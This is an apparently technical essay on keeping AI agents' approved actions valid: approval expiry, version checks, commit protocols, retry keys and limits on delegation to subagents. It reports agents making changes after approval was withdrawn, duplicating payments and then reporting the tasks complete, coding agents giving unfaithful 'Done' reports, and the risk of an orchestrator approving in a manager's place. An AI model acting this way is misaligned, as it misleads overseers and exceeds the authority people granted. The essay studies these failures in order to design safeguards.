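A shorter reservation lifetime makes withdrawals effective sooner, but more reservations expire before anyone can use them. In one test, sixteen workers shared a single process, and using a reservation typically took 342 milliseconds, so almost none with a lifetime of 100 milliseconds succeeded. When each worker had its own process, the delay fell to about 21 milliseconds and over 95% succeeded. For a payment that a person has spent an hour considering, a reservation lifetime of a few seconds would be fine.

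In the invoice example, the coordinator doesn't need a reservation for the manager's approval, because it stores both the approval record and the commit entry. The manager can't withdraw her approval once the commit entry is written, so the coordinator should write it just before the executor sends the transfer. If the payment isn't due until Friday, the coordinator should wait until Friday to commit.

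### What happens without the check

*Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* examines seventeen security advisories about problems, since fixed, in three agent products. In twelve, the software did something the approval had never covered, although nothing had changed in the meantime. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a change, such as an edit to a file or policy, that should have ended it.

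Checking again whether the facts have changed would help with only five of the seventeen advisories. Because of the other twelve, the check must also compare the approved action with the one about to run. But thirteen of the seventeen concern a single product, so these counts aren't evidence of how common either problem is in general.

In a separate study, five models worked on 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change, such as updating a record. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. The test software withdrew the approval or changed one of the conditions while the agent was working. It did this in two different ways for each task, which gives 36 runs per model in each of three settings. The agent got no signal, received a notice, or had a tool for looking up the current status. The table shows how many runs ended with the task complete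 but the change unauthorized:

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |

Fable 5 has fewer runs because its provider's safety filter refused the rest.

The first column overstates the models' carelessness, because in 22 of the 36 runs without a signal, none of the agent's tools could have revealed the change. In the other 14, the agent could have detected the change by rereading the record, but GPT-5.6 Sol made 8 unauthorized changes and Sonnet 5.5 made 9.

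A status tool helps only if the agent uses it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, Sonnet 5.5 in 12, and Qwen in none. Notices worked much better, but they can arrive too late. With notices, Qwen still made 15 unauthorized changes, 12 of them because it sent the final request together with the preparation step, before a notice could reach it. A person can also withdraw an approval after the agent has read its last message, so the service that makes the change also has to check the approval.

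With that check in place, no unauthorized changes went through, but this was guaranteed because the check and the scoring used the same rule. The check also never blocked a run in which nothing had changed, which is more informative.

A refusal doesn't have to end the task. In another test, agents fixed software bugs and published the corrected code. In twelve runs, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable 5 and Sonnet 5.5 lost permission to publish to the live system without being told. After a check of the approval blocked them, they followed their instructions and published to a separately approved test system in eleven of the runs. Without the check, they published all twelve fixes to the live system.

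Ordinary measures of success can miss this problem. In three customer-service tasks from τ-bench, the test software withdrew the customer's permission just before the agent's first change to the database. Four of the five models still completed every task, and they received full marks because the benchmark scores only the final state of the database.

Existing safeguards may not catch an approval that is no longer valid. LangChain's approval step doesn't recheck the approval or the affected data when the action runs. In one set of tests, it carried out all 28 changes that people had approved on the basis of outdated facts. Atomix detects changed data but leaves checking the approval to developers. When the test setup checked only the data, Atomix published ten items, six without a valid approval. When the setup also checked the approval, Atomix published only the four valid items.

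### Any change or only relevant changes?

A version check can also be too strict. In one LangChain test, all five models asked for two changes to the same ticket in a single message, and the reviewer approved both for version 7. The first change moved the ticket to version 8, so the second failed the check. The reviewer had presumably wanted both. If the software had put the two changes in one transaction, it could have checked the version once for both.

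Zheng and colleagues built a test called ShiftGuard to measure how often different checks refuse harmless actions. It covers sixteen operations on computer systems, such as restarting a job or granting someone access. In one example, an agent wants to publish a data snapshot that has passed its quality checks. Before the agent publishes it, either someone adds an audit note or the snapshot fails a later quality check. Either event changes the snapshot's version number from 17 to 18, but only the failed quality check makes publishing it wrong.

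They compared three checks. The broadest blocks the action if anything in the system has changed. A version check blocks it only if the record has changed. The narrowest tests only the facts that make the action acceptable, such as whether the snapshot still passes its quality checks.

| Check | Harmless changes that caused a refusal | Actions safely completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anything changed | 100% | 29.0% |
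| The record changed | 80% | 38.1% |
| A relevant fact changed | 0% | 74.4% |

The last column is a share of all trials, including those where the check should have refused. None of the three let an unsafe action through under the conditions the developers had written down. Without any check, 45.5% of trials ended in an unsafe change.

The narrow check seems clearly better only if nobody has forgotten a condition. Zheng and colleagues added five dangers that the written conditions didn't cover, such as an approval that had expired or a file that a new job had started using. The narrow check missed all five. The version check caught the three that changed the record and missed the two that happened elsewhere in the database. The version check can protect against a problem nobody thought of, but only if the problem changes the record it checks.

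This benchmark's designers chose how often harmless changes occur, so a company shouldn't expect 80% of them to cause refusals in its own systems. It could estimate the rate by counting how often its records change between an approval and the action.

The software also has to keep its own record of which version the agent saw. Some models reported a different version number from the one they had been shown. The small model Phi-4-mini did so in 43.7% of its proposals. When the check relied on the numbers the models reported, 4.9% of decisions across three models led to unsafe changes, because a wrong number sometimes matched the new version. When the check used the software's own record, no decisions led to unsafe changes.

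### Must the original reasons still hold?

He and Yu draw a related distinction between two guarantees. The stricter one, *cognitive serializability*, extends the database idea that simultaneous transactions should have the same result as if they had run one after another. It requires a single moment when everything the agent relied on, including data, documents, company policy and permissions, is still as the agent saw it, and stays that way until the change is safely stored.

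The weaker guarantee, *effect-compatible admission*, allows the facts to change as long as the action is acceptable under the current ones. The software has to check the current facts together. Suppose the company has spent 3,000 euros of a 10,000-euro monthly budget when the agent stages the 4,200-euro payment. If spending then rises to 5,000 euros, the payment still fits, because the total would be 9,200. It also fits if only the budget changes, falling to 8,000 euros. But if both changes happen, the 9,200-euro total exceeds the budget. A program that checks each change against the old value of the other would wrongly allow the payment.

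In He and Yu's simulated purchasing system, outside information changed during 20% of transactions. The strict rule let 80.1% of all transactions through, about as many as if it had rejected every transaction with a change, and the weaker rule let 92.8% through. He and Yu report that no invalid order got through, but one of their test cases treats an order for 60 units as valid even though it would raise the total from 45 to 105, above the limit of 80. Their safety results therefore need to be confirmed.

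The weaker rule has another problem when a person gave the approval. Software can confirm that a payment still fits the budget, but not that the manager would still want to make it. If the supplier sends a corrected invoice for the same amount, every automatic check might pass even though the correction might lead her to refuse.

A sensible compromise is to apply the strict rule to what she judged herself, such as the invoice and the order, and the weaker rule to limits she left to the software. If the company's balance falls from 30,000 to 28,000 euros, nobody needs to ask her again.

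### How quickly approvals go out of date

How soon an approval goes out of date depends on what it covers. Shraga, Eshel and Gorelik (2026), in *Approved Too Late*, studied five simulated systems that adjust themselves, including a sensor network and a program that assigns jobs to servers. An automated reviewer approved or rejected each proposed adjustment. Eight simulation steps later, the correct decision had changed for 48.4% of proposals in the sensor network but only 5.3% in the job program. The sensor network's rate was already close to 48% after one step.

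Of the approvals that were right when given, between 3.4% and 24.7% were wrong after eight steps. These figures can't be converted into hours for a human approval, because the systems are simulated and their steps represent different lengths of time. But they show that a single expiry time for every kind of action would be too long for some and needlessly short for others.

Shraga and colleagues estimate how long an approval will last from how close the situation is to a limit and how fast it has been changing:

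estimated lifetime = distance from the limit ÷ recent rate of change,

up to a fixed maximum. Suppose the company has 10,200 euros in its account when it approves the 4,200-euro payment, and the balance has recently been changing by about 1,500 euros an hour. The balance is 6,000 euros above the minimum needed, so the estimated lifetime is four hours. With 5,000 euros in the account, it would be about half an hour.

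This method reduced the share of outdated approvals to between 0% and 1.8%. In the sensor network, it kept the performance score at −960, the same as with no time limit. A fixed time limit lowered the score to −1,200 because it rejected approvals that were still valid. Shraga and colleagues made this comparison in only one of the five systems.

The formula assumes that the near future will resemble the recent past, but a payroll run could empty the account in a second. A supplier is either blocked or not, so its status gives the formula no distance to measure. The estimate can help a company decide how long an approval should remain valid, but the coordinator still has to check the balance before it commits. Shraga and colleagues also count an approval's age from when the system collected the information, not from when the reviewer answered, so an approval can already be old when the reviewer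 gives it.

### False refusals and stale approvals

A check that refuses too often delays actions and can make the manager review needless repeat requests. The resulting approval fatigue could make her new approvals less careful.

Suppose a company approves 100 payments a month, and the supplier's record changes before 20 of them go out. In 18 cases the change is harmless, such as a new phone number. In the other two, it makes the payment wrong. A version check stops all 20, which leads to 18 needless requests for re-approval. A check of only the relevant facts avoids those requests, but if the developers forgot a condition, it might miss one in ten wrong payments. It would then let through an average of 0.2 wrong payments a month, and at 4,200 euros each, the expected monthly loss would be 840 euros.

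The version check is cheaper if each needless request costs less than 840 ÷ 18, or about 47 euros, and five minutes of the manager's time probably costs less than that. But if a needless request also means missing a deadline and paying the 84-euro late fee, the narrower check is cheaper. The version check becomes more attractive if payments are larger or the developers are less sure of their list of conditions.

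The company can avoid much of this dilemma by storing the supplier's bank details separately from the phone number and giving them their own version number. Any change to the bank details would then stop the payment, even one the developers hadn't anticipated, but a new phone number would not. Tests in *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* support this approach. A check that used a single change counter for a whole service refused all nine harmless cases, while a check limited to the facts that mattered for each action allowed all nine. Both checks refused all six harmful cases.

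When the check does stop an action, the software should explain why. Zheng and colleagues tested how small open models responded when the software blocked an action that a change had made unsafe. When the notice gave only a new version number and the model had a possibly outdated copy of the data, it tried the same action again 48.2% of the time. When the notice included the condition that had failed and its current value, the retry rate fell to 1.6%. The manager needs the same information. If she can see that someone changed the supplier's account number at 15:02, instead of just "Approval no longer valid", she can call the supplier before approving anything else.

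## What if nobody knows whether an approved action took effect?

Suppose every check passes. At 15:21 the coordinator writes the commit entry and the executor sends the 4,200-euro transfer, but the connection drops before the bank replies. The bank may never have received the request, or it may have made the payment and only the reply got lost. The executor sees the same silence in both cases, and whatever it does next could be wrong:

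| What the executor does | If the transfer never happened | If it did |
|---|---|---|
| Sends it again | The supplier gets 4,200 euros | The supplier gets 8,400 euros |
| Records it as paid | The supplier gets nothing, and the late fee applies | The record is correct |
| Asks for the money back | The supplier may return money it never received | The money comes back, and the invoice is unpaid again |
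| Waits | The invoice stays unpaid | The invoice is paid, but the company doesn't know |

The manager's approval doesn't help. She agreed to one payment, and the company doesn't know whether it has already made it.

### Why a database can usually settle the question

A database that loses contact with its coordinator is only temporarily in doubt. X/Open's *Distributed Transaction Processing*, published in 1991, specifies XA, a standard for connecting databases to a coordinator. Under XA, both sides use the same identifier for each transaction. After a failure, the coordinator can request a list of the transactions a database has prepared but not finished. The coordinator looks them up in its log, then has the database commit those it decided to commit and roll back the rest. The database can still do either, because its yes vote guaranteed that it could.

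XA also lets the coordinator skip the prepare phase if only one database is changing anything, and tell that database to commit at once. The database decides whether to commit, forgets the transaction and then replies. X/Open concedes that after some failures the coordinator may not know the outcome.

An ordinary call to a web service is like this shortcut. The bank knows whether it has paid, but it may not give the executor a reliable way to find out. *When Tool Calls Succeed but Workflows Fail* (Trofimov and Novikov, 2026) points out that the outcome then stays unknown until the tool itself provides a way to resolve it. For example, the bank could let the executor check a payment's status, or it could recognize a repeated request and not pay twice.

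### What happened and what the software knows

Trofimov and Novikov describe an agent's work as an *effect history*, which lists events in the outside world separately from the software's observations of them. An observation can be "confirmed", "failed" or "unknown", but the payment itself either happened or didn't. A double payment looks like this:

1. The executor makes a first attempt to pay the invoice.
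2. The bank transfers 4,200 euros.
3. The executor observes "unknown".
4. The executor makes a second attempt.
5. The bank transfers another 4,200 euros.

The executor's log doesn't include the second line, so an auditor who has only the log can't tell whether the first attempt failed and the second was necessary.

Trofimov and Novikov identify eight anomalies, which are patterns that a safe history must not contain. They group them into three families:

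| Family | Anomaly | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty | Duplicated effect | The executor repeats a transfer that had gone through |
| Uncertainty | Missing effect | The coordinator marks the transaction done, but the bank never paid |
| Uncertainty | Orphaned compensation | The software requests a refund without knowing whether it paid |
| Workflow | Residue | A trip is off, but the company still has a non-refundable flight |
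| Workflow | Premature effect | A job offer goes out before approval, and the approver refuses |
| Workflow | Contaminated effect | Invitations name a meeting room whose reservation another agent then cancels |
| Interaction | Conflicting effects | Two agents publish incompatible versions of the same document |
| Interaction | Phantom compensation | A supplier has acted on an offer before the company withdraws it |

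The uncertainty family covers three risky responses to a lost reply: repeating the action, assuming it worked, or trying to undo it. A refund request counts as an anomaly even if the payment did go through, because the software sent the request without confirmation of the payment. Waiting isn't an anomaly, but it leaves the payment unresolved.

Asking a person for approval before any action is sent mainly prevents premature effects. It also reduces residue, because a transaction that aborts before the commit point has no external effects to undo. It can't prevent the uncertainty anomalies, which arise after the person has answered.

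The catalog leaves out planning mistakes. If the manager approves a payment to the wrong supplier and the bank makes it once, the history contains no anomaly.

### Four limits on what software can guarantee

Some of these anomalies are impossible to rule out if the tools offer nothing except a call. Trofimov and Novikov identify four limits:

1. If a tool has no reliable way to establish an outcome, the software can't always finish the task after a lost reply without risking an anomaly.
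2. If two irreversible actions conflict and nothing controls their order, the software has no general way to repair the result.
3. If an outsider has already reacted to an action, undoing the action doesn't undo the reaction.
4. If several irreversible actions use different tools, the software can't guarantee that either all of them or none of them take effect.

They derive these limits from their definitions and leave formal proofs for later. The first is closely related to the two generals problem.

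The fourth limit applies directly to two-phase commit. Suppose a company buying a building has to send the price from one bank and the tax from another, and neither payment should go out without the other. The executor calls the first bank, which pays, but the second bank refuses because it has just frozen the account. The executor can't take back the first payment or force the second. Reversing the order only changes which payment could go out alone, and calling both banks at once doesn't help because each bank still decides independently.

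A crash between the two calls can have the same result. The executor can make the second call after it restarts, but by then the bank may refuse.

Both banks have to set the money aside and promise to pay when told to, as in the prepare phase of two-phase commit. Asking the second bank in advance whether it would pay isn't enough, and no software between the agent and the banks can make that promise for them.

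A transaction can include one service that doesn't offer a prepare phase. The coordinator can have the other services prepare first, call this service last, and commit or abort the rest based on its response. With two such services, the company has to commit to one before the other has responded.

### What tools declare about themselves

A runtime could handle lost replies better if each tool described what it offered. Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a shared standard that lets a tool's developer set four hints:

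- whether the tool only reads
- whether its changes can be destructive
- whether repeating a call with the same arguments is safe
- whether it interacts with outside parties

According to a blog post from Model Context Protocol (2026), software should assume the worst when a hint about a tool is missing, and it shouldn't rely on hints from an untrusted server. A server can declare that a tool only reads files when the tool actually deletes them.

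Trofimov and Novikov counted how developers use these hints. They took a snapshot of the official MCP registry on 27 July 2026 and requested a list of tools from all 9,234 servers with a remote address. About half returned at least one tool, for a total of 98,291. One publisher supplied 44,227 of them, or 45%, and had set all four hints on every one.

| | All tools | Without the largest publisher |
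|---|---|---|
| At least one hint | 74.0% | 52.8% |
| All four hints | 61.7% | 30.3% |
| No hints | 26.0% | 47.2% |
| Declares a destructive operation | 3.1% | 3.2% |

The 3.1% figure doesn't mean the other tools are harmless. Many declare nothing, and the hint about destructive changes applies only to tools that aren't read-only, so just 12.9% of all tools have a meaningful value for it. MCP also contrasts "destructive" with "additive", so a developer could reasonably label an email tool non-destructive, even though nobody can unsend an email. A company shouldn't rely on this hint to decide which actions need approval.

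The hints also don't specify how a runtime can recover from a lost reply. None of them supplies an idempotency key or describes how to look up an outcome or undo an action. Trofimov and Novikov conclude that the hints can't fully express any of the capabilities needed to rule out the eight anomalies. A tool may still offer some of these capabilities, but a developer has to check each tool individually.

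The newest version of MCP makes a separate key more important. According to Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), if a connection breaks before the answer arrives, the client must send the request again with a new request identifier, so the payment service can't use that identifier to recognize a repeat. If the tool doesn't accept a key as an argument, a client that resends automatically may pay twice.

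### When is it safe to send the transfer again?

According to *RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026), a retry is justified if the service guarantees that a repeat with the same key has no second effect, or if there is proof that the original attempt has ended without any effect and can't take effect later. A retry that meets neither condition may still turn out well, but only by luck.

The first condition is easier to meet for payments, because many payment companies accept idempotency keys. *The Idempotency-Key HTTP Header Field* (Jena, Dalal and Tishkin, 2026), still a draft, proposes a common format for them. The client creates a unique key for each request, and the service stores it. If the client repeats a request that has finished, the service returns a response consistent with the first result. If the first request is still being processed, the service returns a conflict error and the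 client can try again later. The service rejects a request that reuses the key with a different amount or recipient.

Keys can expire. In Liu and colleagues' test, the service keeps them for 24 hours. If the bank did the same, a key from Friday afternoon would give no protection on Monday morning.

The executor should store the key before the first attempt and never let the model choose it. Liu and colleagues showed models the correct key alongside an invalid one. GPT-5.6 Luna retried with the correct key in only 10 of 40 cases when they labeled the invalid key "Candidate recovery key", but in 39 of 40 when they labeled it "Alternative key string". The larger GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra chose correctly every time, but there is no reason to leave the choice to any model for a bank transfer.

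*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) proposes computing the key from the agent, the type of action, its content and the time period. As with the timestamp in the programming course's exercise, recomputing the key in a later period would produce a new one and could lead to a second payment. Without the time period, two equal monthly payments could get the same key, and the second could be mistaken for a retry and skipped. For the invoice, the key can instead come from the transaction's identifier, which stays the same for every retry and differs for every new payment.

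If the bank doesn't accept keys, the executor can look for the payment in the account. Finding it confirms that the payment went through, but not finding it may only mean that the bank is still processing the request.

Li (2026) proves in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* that no amount of checking solves this problem in general. After a request times out, the service might never carry it out, or might carry it out much later. Until the service acts, every check gives the same result in both cases. A program that eventually resends the request in the first case will therefore also resend it in the second, and if the original is slow enough, both the original and the resent request take effect.

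Li tested nine models in a simulated office, with services for payments, email and other work. When a request had taken effect but the reply was lost, the six strongest models almost always checked before retrying, and they duplicated the action in 0.5% of runs. When the request was still being processed, they duplicated it in 56% of runs. When every service accepted keys, the duplicate rate for four models across a mix of failures fell from 28% to 4%. The remaining duplicates came from agents that left out the key on the first attempt or changed it on the second. Agents retried slow requests with the original key 432 times, and none of those retries caused a duplicate.

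Waiting before checking works if the service guarantees a maximum processing time. If the bank finishes every transfer within ten minutes and its account view is at most two minutes out of date, a transfer that doesn't appear after twelve minutes won't happen. But in Li's test with delays of up to two hours, a policy of waiting an hour still led to duplicates in 16% of runs. The policy took an average of 50 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes for software that attached keys automatically.

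Strong models were safer when a service offered no way to check whether an action had taken effect. They duplicated actions in 13% of those runs, compared with about 30% for services that offered a check but no keys, because they usually asked a human operator instead of trusting a misleading result.

These rates come from deliberately injected failures, so they don't measure how often duplicates occur in ordinary work. Still, the agent reported the task as completed in 90% of the runs with a duplicate, so a company can't rely on it to notice duplicates.

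### What to do after a crash

The executor may also crash while waiting for the bank. It must log each attempt before sending the request so that, when it recovers, it can check what it might already have sent.

After a restart, the coordinator reads the last recorded state of each transaction:

| State in the log | What the coordinator does |
|---|---|
| Open | Aborts, and the agent can propose the transaction again |
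| Staged | Checks that the staged actions and any holds are intact, then gives the manager the rest of her time to answer |
| Approved | Checks the approval again, then commits or aborts |
| Releasing | Checks the log for each side effect separately |
| Outcome unknown | Keeps looking for evidence |
| Done or aborted | Keeps the result and repeats it to any participant that missed it |

In the *releasing* state, the coordinator leaves confirmed side effects alone. If the log has no record of an attempt at a side effect, the executor can carry it out now. If the log has a record of an attempt but no answer, the outcome is unknown.

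*Cordon* is similarly cautious. If a transaction was prepared but the log contains no sign that anything ran, the software can abort it automatically. If the log shows that execution started but contains only some of the results, a person has to review the transaction, because the software can't prove how far a command got.

For a transfer whose outcome is unknown, the executor can proceed as follows:

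1. If the bank accepts keys and still remembers this one, send the identical request again with the same key.
2. Otherwise, look up the transfer by its reference. A completed payment or a final rejection settles the question.
3. If the bank can't find the transfer, wait until its guaranteed processing time has passed and check again.
4. If the bank gives no such guarantee, bring the case to the manager.

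Repeating the request with the same key doesn't require new approval, because it can't cause a second payment. A request with a new key could cause a second payment, so it needs a new approval record.

If the manager sees "Payment failed. Try again?", she may pay twice. She should instead see that the bank hasn't confirmed the transfer, that the money may already have gone and that nobody should pay by hand. She can then call the bank and record what it tells her, as evidence of what happened rather than permission to act.

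### Which action should go first?

The ledger, the bank and the mail server don't share a commit protocol, so the invoice transaction can also stop halfway. The company can't rule this out, but it can choose the order that leaves the least harmful result:

| What has happened when the release stops | Result |
|---|---|
| Ledger entry only | The invoice looks paid but isn't, and the company may owe the late fee |
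| Transfer only | The invoice looks unpaid, so a colleague may pay it again |
| Email only | The supplier expects money that nobody has sent |
| Ledger entry and transfer | The supplier has the money but no email |
| Ledger entry and email | Both sides believe the invoice is paid, so the mistake may go unnoticed |
| Transfer and email | A colleague may still pay again |

If the release follows the order used earlier (ledger, transfer, email) and stops partway, it leaves either the ledger entry alone or the ledger entry and the transfer. A missing email is a minor problem. A ledger entry without a transfer is more serious, but it can be corrected and doesn't lead anyone to pay twice.

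A better ledger entry would mark the invoice as "payment in progress" until the bank confirms the payment. Colleagues would then know not to pay it, and an entry that stayed in that state for an hour would show that something had gone wrong. The manager would have to approve both ledger changes as part of the transaction.

The executor shouldn't send the email while the outcome of the transfer is unknown, because the email could give the supplier false information.

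### Ending a transaction by hand

Sometimes a person has to decide before all the evidence is available. Mohan and colleagues let an operator force a blocked database to commit or abort. XA's term for this is a *heuristic decision*, and under XA the database can also make one by itself. An administrator of a Progress database can force the outcome by hand, but if the coordinator returns with the opposite decision, someone has to repair the data manually. Red Hat explains that automatic repair is difficult because the software would need to understand what the changes mean.

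XA requires a database that makes such a decision to report whether it committed, rolled back or did some of each, and to keep a record of this until the coordinator allows it to delete the record. This applies even if the database's decision matched the coordinator's.

If the manager can't reach the bank, she makes a similar guess when she marks the invoice as paid or orders another transfer. But she knows the decision was to pay and doesn't know whether the bank carried it out, whereas the database administrator doesn't know what the coordinator decided. Her guess can't settle the outcome, so the coordinator should record it as an assumption, with her name and reasons, and keep the case open until the bank statement arrives.

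Suppose it is 16:55, and she has to choose between sending a second transfer and risking the 84-euro fee. Let *p* be the probability that the first transfer went through. If the company could never recover a duplicate, the costs are the same as in the earlier case of paying without her answer, so she should pay again only if *p* is below 2%. If she thinks the supplier would return a duplicate nine times out of ten, the expected cost of paying again falls from 4,200*p* to 420*p*, and the threshold rises to about 17%. When a connection drops after the request has gone out, *p* is probably well above both thresholds, so she should usually wait and risk the fee.

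## How do subagents take part?

The agent that pays the supplier's invoice could act as an orchestrator and start three subagents, one each for the ledger entry, the bank transfer and the email. The finance manager still wants to make one decision about all three side effects. Databases had a similar problem when a process on one machine started processes on other machines, which then started more.

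### Commit over a tree

R\*, the experimental database for which Mohan and colleagues designed presumed abort, ran each transaction as a tree of processes. A process communicated only with the one directly above it and those directly below it, and might not know that any others existed. The decision to commit worked like this:

1. The process at the top sends a prepare message to its children, and each child passes it on to its own children.
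2. A process without children checks its own part and votes.
3. A process in the middle waits for all its children's votes. It votes yes only if its own part is ready and no child has voted no. Otherwise it votes no and tells the children that voted yes to abort.
4. The process at the top decides. Each process in the middle records the decision, acknowledges it and passes it down.

When a process in the middle of the tree votes yes, it promises that it and every process below it can commit. If it then crashes, the processes below it have to wait for it to recover, even if the process at the top has already decided.

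A process that has changed nothing can send a "read" vote and drop out before the decision. Similarly, a subagent that only compares the invoice with the order has nothing to release. However, the manager relies on that comparison, so before committing, the coordinator still has to check that the order hasn't changed.

*Nested Transactions* (Moss, 1981) describes transactions that contain smaller ones, called subtransactions. A subtransaction can commit, but its changes become permanent only if every transaction that contains it also commits. If it aborts, the system permanently undoes its changes, but the surrounding transaction can retry that part or continue without it.

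Retrying only the subagents that failed makes success more likely than restarting all of them. Suppose each of the three subagents independently has a 90% chance of staging its part correctly. All three succeed on the first attempt about 73% of the time. Restarting all three once after a failure raises this to about 93%, and restarting only the ones that failed raises it to about 97%.

An agent system can use both designs. While the subagents are working, one can fail without ending the transaction, as in Moss's design. Once the set of actions is complete, a single no vote aborts the whole transaction, as in R\*.

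### What a subagent's success means

When the bank subagent finishes successfully, the transfer is prepared, but no money has moved. The subagent can't release the transfer because only the executor has the bank credential. The payment tool should therefore return "staged, not sent" instead of "success". Otherwise, the orchestrator may tell the manager that the company has paid.

Moss applies the same principle to checks, which should not be printed until the outermost transaction completes. If a crash leaves it unclear whether a check was printed, Moss would rather omit it and alert an operator than risk printing it twice.

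Flattening the R\* tree, so that the ledger, payment and mail software vote directly to the coordinator, is simpler than copying it exactly. In an exact copy, the orchestrator would be an intermediate process that collects the subagents' votes, but the orchestrator is a language model, and a model shouldn't coordinate. R\* sent its commit messages along the tree because its processes already had connections there. An agent's runtime already handles every tool call, so it needs no new connections.

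With three subagents, the invoice payment runs as follows:

1. At 14:05 the orchestrator proposes the payment. The coordinator opens a transaction and lists the required voters and the three subagents that may add actions.
2. Each subagent prepares its part using the ledger, payment or mail software. The software saves the exact action and votes yes, and the subagent reports that its part is staged.
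3. At 14:07, with no calls pending, the coordinator seals the transaction and sends the manager one request.
4. She approves at 15:20. The coordinator commits a minute later, and the executor carries out the three actions in the usual order.

The subagents can shut down after the second step, because the executor has everything it needs.

### Four things that can go wrong

| Problem | What happens to the transaction |
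|---|---|
| The bank subagent never reports | It continues if the transfer is staged in time, and otherwise aborts |
| The email subagent stages something after sealing | It aborts, and a new transaction begins |
| The orchestrator crashes after the approval | It continues |
| The manager strikes out the email | It aborts, and a new transaction begins with the other two actions |

If the bank subagent stops responding, the coordinator first checks whether the payment software already has the transfer. If it does, the missing report doesn't matter, but the coordinator should stop the subagent from adding anything else. If it doesn't, the orchestrator can start a replacement subagent while the other two parts stay staged.

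Before the replacement starts, the coordinator must cancel the first subagent's permission to stage actions. Otherwise both subagents might stage a transfer, and the transaction would pay the supplier twice. This requirement is the permitted-path condition from *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects*. If the payment software still has no transfer when time runs out, the whole transaction aborts, because the ledger entry and the email would be wrong without it.

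In the database system R\*, a process could start new processes even after receiving the prepare message, for example to update other copies of the data. Late additions are more dangerous in the invoice example because the manager may already be reading the request. If the email subagent tries to add a second email at 14:30, the coordinator should reject it and abort the transaction, following the rule Mohammadi and colleagues use in Atomix. Ignoring the second email would be less disruptive, but an addition after sealing suggests that the set was incomplete, and the next late item could be a correction to the account number. The coordinator can't abort after the commit point, so an email added after that would need its own transaction.

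An orchestrator crash at 15:20 does little harm, because the coordinator has the sealed transaction and the approval record in durable storage. The payment can go ahead while the orchestrator restarts. The restarted orchestrator must look up the existing transaction before doing anything else, or it may begin the job again and stage a second payment. If someone stopped the orchestrator because it was misbehaving, the coordinator should abort the transaction. The runtime therefore has to record whether the orchestrator crashed or a person cancelled its task.

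Finally, the manager may approve the ledger entry and the transfer but reject the email, perhaps because she would rather phone the supplier. The coordinator can't commit the original transaction, because she hasn't approved all of it. Ordinary software can build a new transaction from the two approved actions without involving the subagents. The ledger and payment software vote again, and the manager confirms the shorter list, which might take one extra tap.

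The developer should mark the email as optional and the transfer and ledger entry as inseparable. Without the ledger entry, a colleague might pay the invoice again, and without the transfer, the email would be false. If the approver strikes out the transfer or the ledger entry, the coordinator should treat her answer as a no.

### Can an orchestrator approve for the manager?

An orchestrator may reject a subagent's work and assign tasks that don't need approval, such as reading the order. It must not approve actions in the manager's place. Otherwise it could get around any approval requirement by giving the action to a subagent and approving it itself.

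Common law has a similar rule for people. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), an agent may not delegate its authority without the principal's express or implied permission, except for purely ministerial acts, which require no judgement. Filling in a transfer form from an invoice is arguably ministerial, but deciding to pay is not. The law doesn't settle these questions in advance, however. When someone approves an AI agent's request through the messaging service Slack, the software immediately changes what the agent can access, and any legal ruling on whether that person had the authority to approve it comes later.

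*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) proposes signed permissions that enforce the rule in software. Each permission to use a tool has one of three settings: the agent may act alone, a person must confirm, or the action is forbidden. An agent may pass on a narrower permission but can't weaken the setting, so "confirm cannot become auto downstream". The software checks every signature in the chain, starting with the principal's. Racioppi hasn't finished building the system or measured how well it works.

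*DelegateGuard* (2026) states the narrowing as a set of conditions, including:

operations(child) ⊆ operations(parent)

destinations(child) ⊆ destinations(parent)

depth(child) < depth(parent)

A subagent can't do anything its parent couldn't do or send data anywhere its parent couldn't. A depth limit restricts further delegation, and an agent with depth zero can't delegate at all. In the paper's example, an orchestrator may summarize confidential contracts and send the results to the user or to internal systems. It can give a formatting subagent permission to send them only to the user. If the orchestrator tries to add an outside web address, the software refuses before the subagent receives any work.

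These conditions don't limit totals. An orchestrator with a 5,000-euro limit could give each of three subagents a 5,000-euro limit. Each would stay within the orchestrator's limit, but together they could stage 15,000 euros of payments. The software has to count all three against one shared budget. *Bounded Agents* (2026) does this with ceilings on cumulative damage, irreversible effects and computation, among other things. The infrastructure keeps the count, and no agent can raise a ceiling. Racioppi lists the effect of delegation on such quotas as an open question.

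The review *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) finds that several proposals agree on narrowing permissions at each step and preserving the chain, but describes this as an intuition shared by a few early sources. Narrowing is straightforward for the invoice, where the email subagent may stage one email to the supplier's address and has no access to the payment software.

### Why a summary isn't enough

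The same review points out that information can get lost at each step of delegation. An orchestrator may give a subagent only part of the user's request, and the subagent may then call a tool with a credential that identifies the software but not the user. Information can also get lost on the way back. The bank subagent might report "transfer staged to supplier", which the orchestrator shortens to "invoice ready to pay". Neither message includes the account number, so the manager can't notice that it is wrong.

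A report can also be false even when the agent did much of the work correctly. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent that merged some code, passed 225 tests, uploaded the result to the wrong branch and reported "Done". Another agent reported a new fix as "deployed and healthy" based on a check of the previous version.

The software that stages each action should send the action's exact content directly to the coordinator, which uses it to build the manager's request. Racioppi's design similarly shows the reviewer the actual tool call next to the rule that requires confirmation.

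With several subagents, it matters even more that the manager gets a single request. One danger of such systems, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), is that oversight can become overloaded faster than people can intervene.

### What if a participant misreports?

*Method for Distributed Transaction Commit and Recovery Using Byzantine Agreement* (Mohan, Strong and Finkelstein, 1983) distinguishes errors of omission from errors of commission. A vote that never arrives is an error of omission, while a coordinator that sends "commit" to one bank and "abort" to another makes an error of commission. Ordinary tree commit keeps the data consistent through any number of omissions, but a single error of commission can leave a transfer half committed.

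Their algorithm keeps the voting phase and replaces the second phase with Byzantine agreement, a method by which machines can agree on a message even if some of them behave arbitrarily:

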